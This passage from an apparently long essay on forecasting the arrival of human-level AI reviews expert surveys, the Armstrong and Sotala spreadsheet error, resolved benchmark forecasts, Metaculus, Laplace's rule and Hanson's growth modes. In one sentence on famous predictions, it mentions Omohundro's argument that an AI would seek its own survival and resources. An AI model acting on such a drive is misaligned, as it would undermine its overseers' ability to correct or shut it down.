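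Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, researchers could not tell from this whether *r* is above 1. In Davidson's equation, twice as much research immediately doubles the growth rate, whatever the value of *r*. The value of *r* matters only later, when it determines whether the pace keeps rising as ideas get harder to find. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computation or data would be a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in its conclusion. To estimate *r*, researchers would need several years of figures for both progress and the research effort behind it, including work done by AI. The companies that have these figures do not publish most of them.

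## Forecasts from expert judgement and base rates

Forecasters can ask experts for a date, or count how often comparable events have happened before, instead of extending a measured trend. They can use either method without a theory of how minds work, but they have to describe what the machine must do, and they nearly always describe it by comparison with people.

### Surveys from 1972 to 2024

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) contains the earliest known poll. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their answers were split roughly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The respondents were far less optimistic than Simon or Minsky had been. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that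 almost three quarters of the answers could still be right. The 50-year period ended in 2022, so only the answers of more than 50 years can still be right.

Michie wrote that nobody had an objective basis for such forecasts, and he offered the poll only as a sample of opinion. In the same article, 15 years before Moravec's book, he explained what people later called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at walking around and handling objects, but nobody has told them so, and they assume that what feels simple is simple. He warned against this kind of introspection and recommended robotics research as a cure.

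Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the next well-known poll in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked several groups, including people at conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives the results for 170 respondents, whose median dates for high-level machine intelligence were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. At the AGI conference 64% of delegates replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited, so the sample favoured people who had chosen to work on general intelligence. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that such selection makes the median date about two decades earlier.

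The computer scientist Oren Etzioni got more cautious answers when he polled 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. He offered only those four answers, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500.

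AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, which avoids relying on volunteers from one school of thought. Some respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of advanced AI, and others give their probabilities for fixed years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move this date by 10 to 15 years.

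| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the third from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A separate team asked a similar question in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" people can do. The team also resurveyed some people from the 2016 survey. Their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

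AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The answers were 21 months old at publication, so the respondents had not yet seen GPT-5 or a general-purpose model win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad.

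### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour applies the same standard to every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for full automation of labour should therefore be no later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, but it is 56 to 105 years later.

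Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But in both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large.

One possible cause is what respondents thought about just before answering. Those who were asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job they can may well give a later date than people who consider "every task" in the abstract. If so, the answer depends on which human work each respondent thinks is hardest, and introspection could affect survey results without anyone recording it.

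Respondents can also understand the same words differently. AI Impacts compares two researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed about machines "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean a human-like machine, one that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever it could do. Nils Nilsson took it to mean a human-level machine, one that could perform around 80% of human jobs. We know this only because Kruel let them explain their answers. If a questionnaire had asked only for a year, their dates would have been averaged as if they were forecasts of the same thing.

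Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small and conducted online, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The respondents who said AGI exists may not disagree with those in AI Impacts' sample about what machines can do, since they were using a looser definition.

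### The 95 predictions and the spreadsheet error

Surveys are more systematic than published predictions, which come from whoever wanted to make them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 published dates for human-level AI, from a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's date from a poll, so all the respondents to a poll counted as one prediction.

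The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The idea failed, because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy gave a date within five years of that person's expected death.

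Their most quoted result was that the 62 predictions from experts had almost the same spread over time as the 33 from non-experts. They thought psychology would lead us to expect this. Experts tend to judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that kind of feedback.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data had a column for how each person had arrived at a prediction, but none for whether the person was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority" in that column. An AI researcher who gave an argument for his date was therefore counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who attributed the disputed forecast to Minsky, was counted as an expert.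 Good, Moravec, Brooks, Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the type of person who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
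| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Experts and non-experts differ in their forecasts, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Surveys also find differences. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, experts typically gave dates for high-level machine intelligence that were decades later than those non-experts gave. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* found that the American public expected it sooner than researchers did, and argued that the gap was too large for different definitions to explain. By 2026, the public gave later dates than experts on some questions.

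Grace's correction removes one reason to think that experts have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive, but it is not evidence that they have any. AGI researchers may predict early dates because they understand the problem better, or because people who expect success soon are more likely to choose that career. Correcting the misread column does not change the wide disagreement among the predictions, so most of them must still be wrong by decades.

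### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and Sotala repeated the mistaken comparison in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), a paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that appeared before Grace found the error. Most of the paper consists of case studies that the error does not affect.

Armstrong and colleagues began with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM thought that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months. Armstrong and colleagues suggest two unstated reasons for this confidence. The organisers had a record of solving complicated problems by starting with simple models, and they trusted human intuition about which tasks are hard. Since computers could already do mathematics that few people could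 manage, that intuition implied that English would not be much harder.

If that is right, the organisers relied on something close to introspection. But Armstrong and colleagues admit that their reconstruction is subjective, and they do not claim that the organisers reasoned this way. Like the guess about Simon, it is a plausible guess about unpublished motives, so it cannot count as a documented case.

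Dreyfus, an outsider with no experience of computing, did much better than the experts. He foresaw that programs would have trouble with ambiguity and context, although he was wrong about what digital computers could ultimately do. A sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the experts over him. Credentials were a poor guide here, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that most outsiders' predictions are wrong too.

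Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing two extra years for each. The volunteers rated about 42% true or weakly true, which is respectable because many of the predictions were specific. Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 (94%) in one review and 127 out of 147 (86%) in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steady exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgement.

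The other two cases were arguments rather than dated forecasts. In 2008 Steve Omohundro made an early version of Bostrom's argument about survival and resources. Armstrong and colleagues found it convincing as a description of what could happen, but were less convinced that it would happen. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could behave exactly like a person who understands Chinese without understanding any Chinese itself. His argument doesn't limit how well a computer could perform, but Armstrong and colleagues still drew from it the prediction that a team using brain-like components should succeed before one using ordinary programming. They thought it was too early to judge that prediction. It is still hard to judge, because today's most capable models are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain but run on ordinary chips.

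### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI until the AI arrives or the forecast date passes, and even then a single result is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. Survey respondents in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task within nine years. Machines could not do so by 2025, as someone who assigned 10% would have expected. Forecasts about particular tests are more informative.

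In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks. The forecasters worked on a platform called Hypermind. A year later he compared their central estimates with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
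| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images that somebody has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics and slightly overestimated progress on altered images. But Steinhardt found that his new forecasts for June 2023 and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were well calibrated, meaning that results fell within the stated ranges about as often as predicted.

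The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its participants included superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions about politics and economics) and specialists. In 2025 the institute checked how much probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
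| Score reached in competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached in multiple-choice exams | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached in understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. For the olympiad, the superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, which were ten and five years too late. If we apply the likelihood rule, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results, the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. That ratio would be overwhelming if the four results were independent, but they are closer to one surprise than to four because the same general progress in language models produced all of them.

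AI researchers have made larger errors. Researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

These recent forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, whereas Simon and Good overestimated it. The most likely reason is the type of question. Almost every recent forecast that has resolved concerns a benchmark with checkable answers, where machines have advanced fastest, while the early failures were mostly about beating chess champions or matching the whole human mind. A forecaster should probably expect the next mathematics benchmark to be solved sooner than experts say. It is much less clear that the forecast date for automating all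 occupations should move earlier by as much.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts repeatedly, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026 it asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts were:

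| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

An increase in the horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings. The experts expected this to take a little over eight months, or about seven months per doubling, which is close to METR's long-run average. The horizon had recently been doubling about every four months, and at that pace it would pass six hours by December. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, while the survey was still open. If Naam's figure of about four hours for that model is right, it had already exceeded all three groups' forecasts for the end of the year.

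The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, which at their own pace would happen by about September 2027. A date of 2030 means each doubling after 2026 takes more than two years. Some experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, but people may also answer each question by intuition. The institute itself said in a 2026 report on the future of AI research that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

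The panel's forecast for AGI uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Newspapers could easily report it as 50% by leaving out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

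Strictly, this question is about what panelists will say, much as Turing's prediction was about how people would speak of machines in 2000. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the organisers said they had also asked panel members to list AI's cognitive limitations and turned the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next round. This makes vague opinions testable, but what experts list as a limitation depends partly on what they find easy themselves.

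### Metaculus

Metaculus avoids vague wording by listing exact tests. For its "weakly general" AI, a single system has to pass a type of Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and on questions about ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old video game. Its stricter question adds, among other things, a longer Turing test and the assembly of a model car. These criteria also rest on assumptions about people, because they use tests that would reveal general ability in a person. KataGo and the early language benchmarks show that such tests can be very poor evidence of general ability in a machine. The date on which either question resolves also depends on whether anyone gives one system all the tests.

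The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI fell from about 2042 to about 2028 over a few months in 2022. Sarma and colleagues report that over several years Metaculus forecasts shortened from 50 years away to about five years away in 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. In July 2026 the median was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the stricter definition, so the stricter forecast had moved slightly later.

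Neither question has been settled, but the shift towards earlier dates is some evidence about the forecasters. A forecaster who expects to shorten her estimate next year should shorten it now, so the direction of a good forecast's next change should be unpredictable. Each year without AGI should also push the median slightly later, because the earliest dates drop out. A median that keeps getting earlier for years therefore suggests that forecasters were slow to react to the evidence, unless the technology repeatedly surprised everyone. Extrapolating the shift would still be a mistake, because if forecasters have now caught up, the next change is as likely to be towards later dates.

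### Laplace's rule

Another group of methods uses base rates, which show how often something has happened in comparable cases. The simplest was published by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. Suppose we know nothing about the yearly chance of an event, so that before any trials every value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. If the event has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens next year is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). To get the chance that it happens within the next *m* years, we multiply the chances of failure for each year and subtract the product from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

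chance within *m* years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop, without producing human-level AI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that they will produce it within the next ten years is 10 ÷ (70 + 10 + 1), or about 12%.

The rule has an absurd implication. With *n* = 0 and *m* = 1 it gives 1/2, so in 1956 it would have put the chance of human-level AI within a year at 50%. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, on what he called semi-informative priors, replaced this with a lower starting value. If *p* is the chance of success in the first trial, the formula becomes:

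chance within *m* trials = *m* ÷ (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson preferred about 1/300 for a calendar year, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He based these values on how often people had achieved comparable goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures or inventing technologies that transformed society.

He also varied the start date and the unit of trial. One might start the count in 2012, when neural networks began to win image contests, if one sees earlier work as a different enterprise. One could also count research effort rather than years. If effort grows by about 7% a year, the next decade will contain as much research as all the previous ones combined, so it should count as 70 trials instead of 10.

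| Chance in the first trial | Years since 1956 | Years since 2012 | Research effort since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 16% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

All twelve answers cover the same ten years and are based on the same fact, that human-level AI has not yet arrived. The example uses the same *p* for every unit of trial, but Davidson did not. The start date hardly matters when the starting chance is low, because a few dozen failures are weak evidence against something we already thought improbable. The unit of trial matters much more. Davidson's own central estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

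The calculation deliberately ignores how capable machines already are. It would give the same result in 2026 if the best program could only play draughts. It is therefore best as a starting point, to which a forecaster adds other evidence with the likelihood rule. Suppose that recent progress is five times as likely if human-level AI will arrive within ten years as if it will not. Laplace's 12% then rises to 41%, and the 2.6% from Davidson's preferred value rises to 12%. (The factor of five is invented.)

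The comparison with human intelligence enters the formula only when someone counts the failures. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. By that standard every year so far is a failure, but 22.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI has already arrived. The formula also treats each year as a complete success or failure, although machines have reached human level at one task after another.

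### Hanson's growth modes

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson drew on economic history rather than evidence about minds. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of steady growth described them well: hunting, farming and industry. Within each period the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred, and it grew about a hundred times as fast as in the period before. If the pattern continues, a new period could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days or weeks rather than years.

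An economy that doubles every 15 years takes eight doublings, or 120 years, to grow by a factor of 256, so the date of the next transition depends on when industrial growth began. Counting from 1900 gives 2020, and counting from 1950 gives 2070. If the new economy grows a hundred times as fast, it doubles about every eight weeks.

The pattern consists of only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and the estimates of output for most of the two million years are very rough. Armstrong and colleagues tested the model by imagining slightly different histories. A colder climate could have delayed farming, and Europe without large coal reserves might have industrialised much later. If such accidents could have shifted the dates of the transitions, the intervals between them are a poor basis for predicting the next transition. Armstrong and colleagues judged that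 Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, would survive most such changes as long as technological civilisation, and probably free markets, continued.

Hanson needs no assumptions about human intelligence to predict faster growth. To forecast AI, however, he has to say what would cause that growth, and he expects it to come from machines that can replace human workers, most likely computer copies of human brains. The growth record doesn't support this step, because a new source of growth unrelated to machine intelligence would fit the curves equally well.
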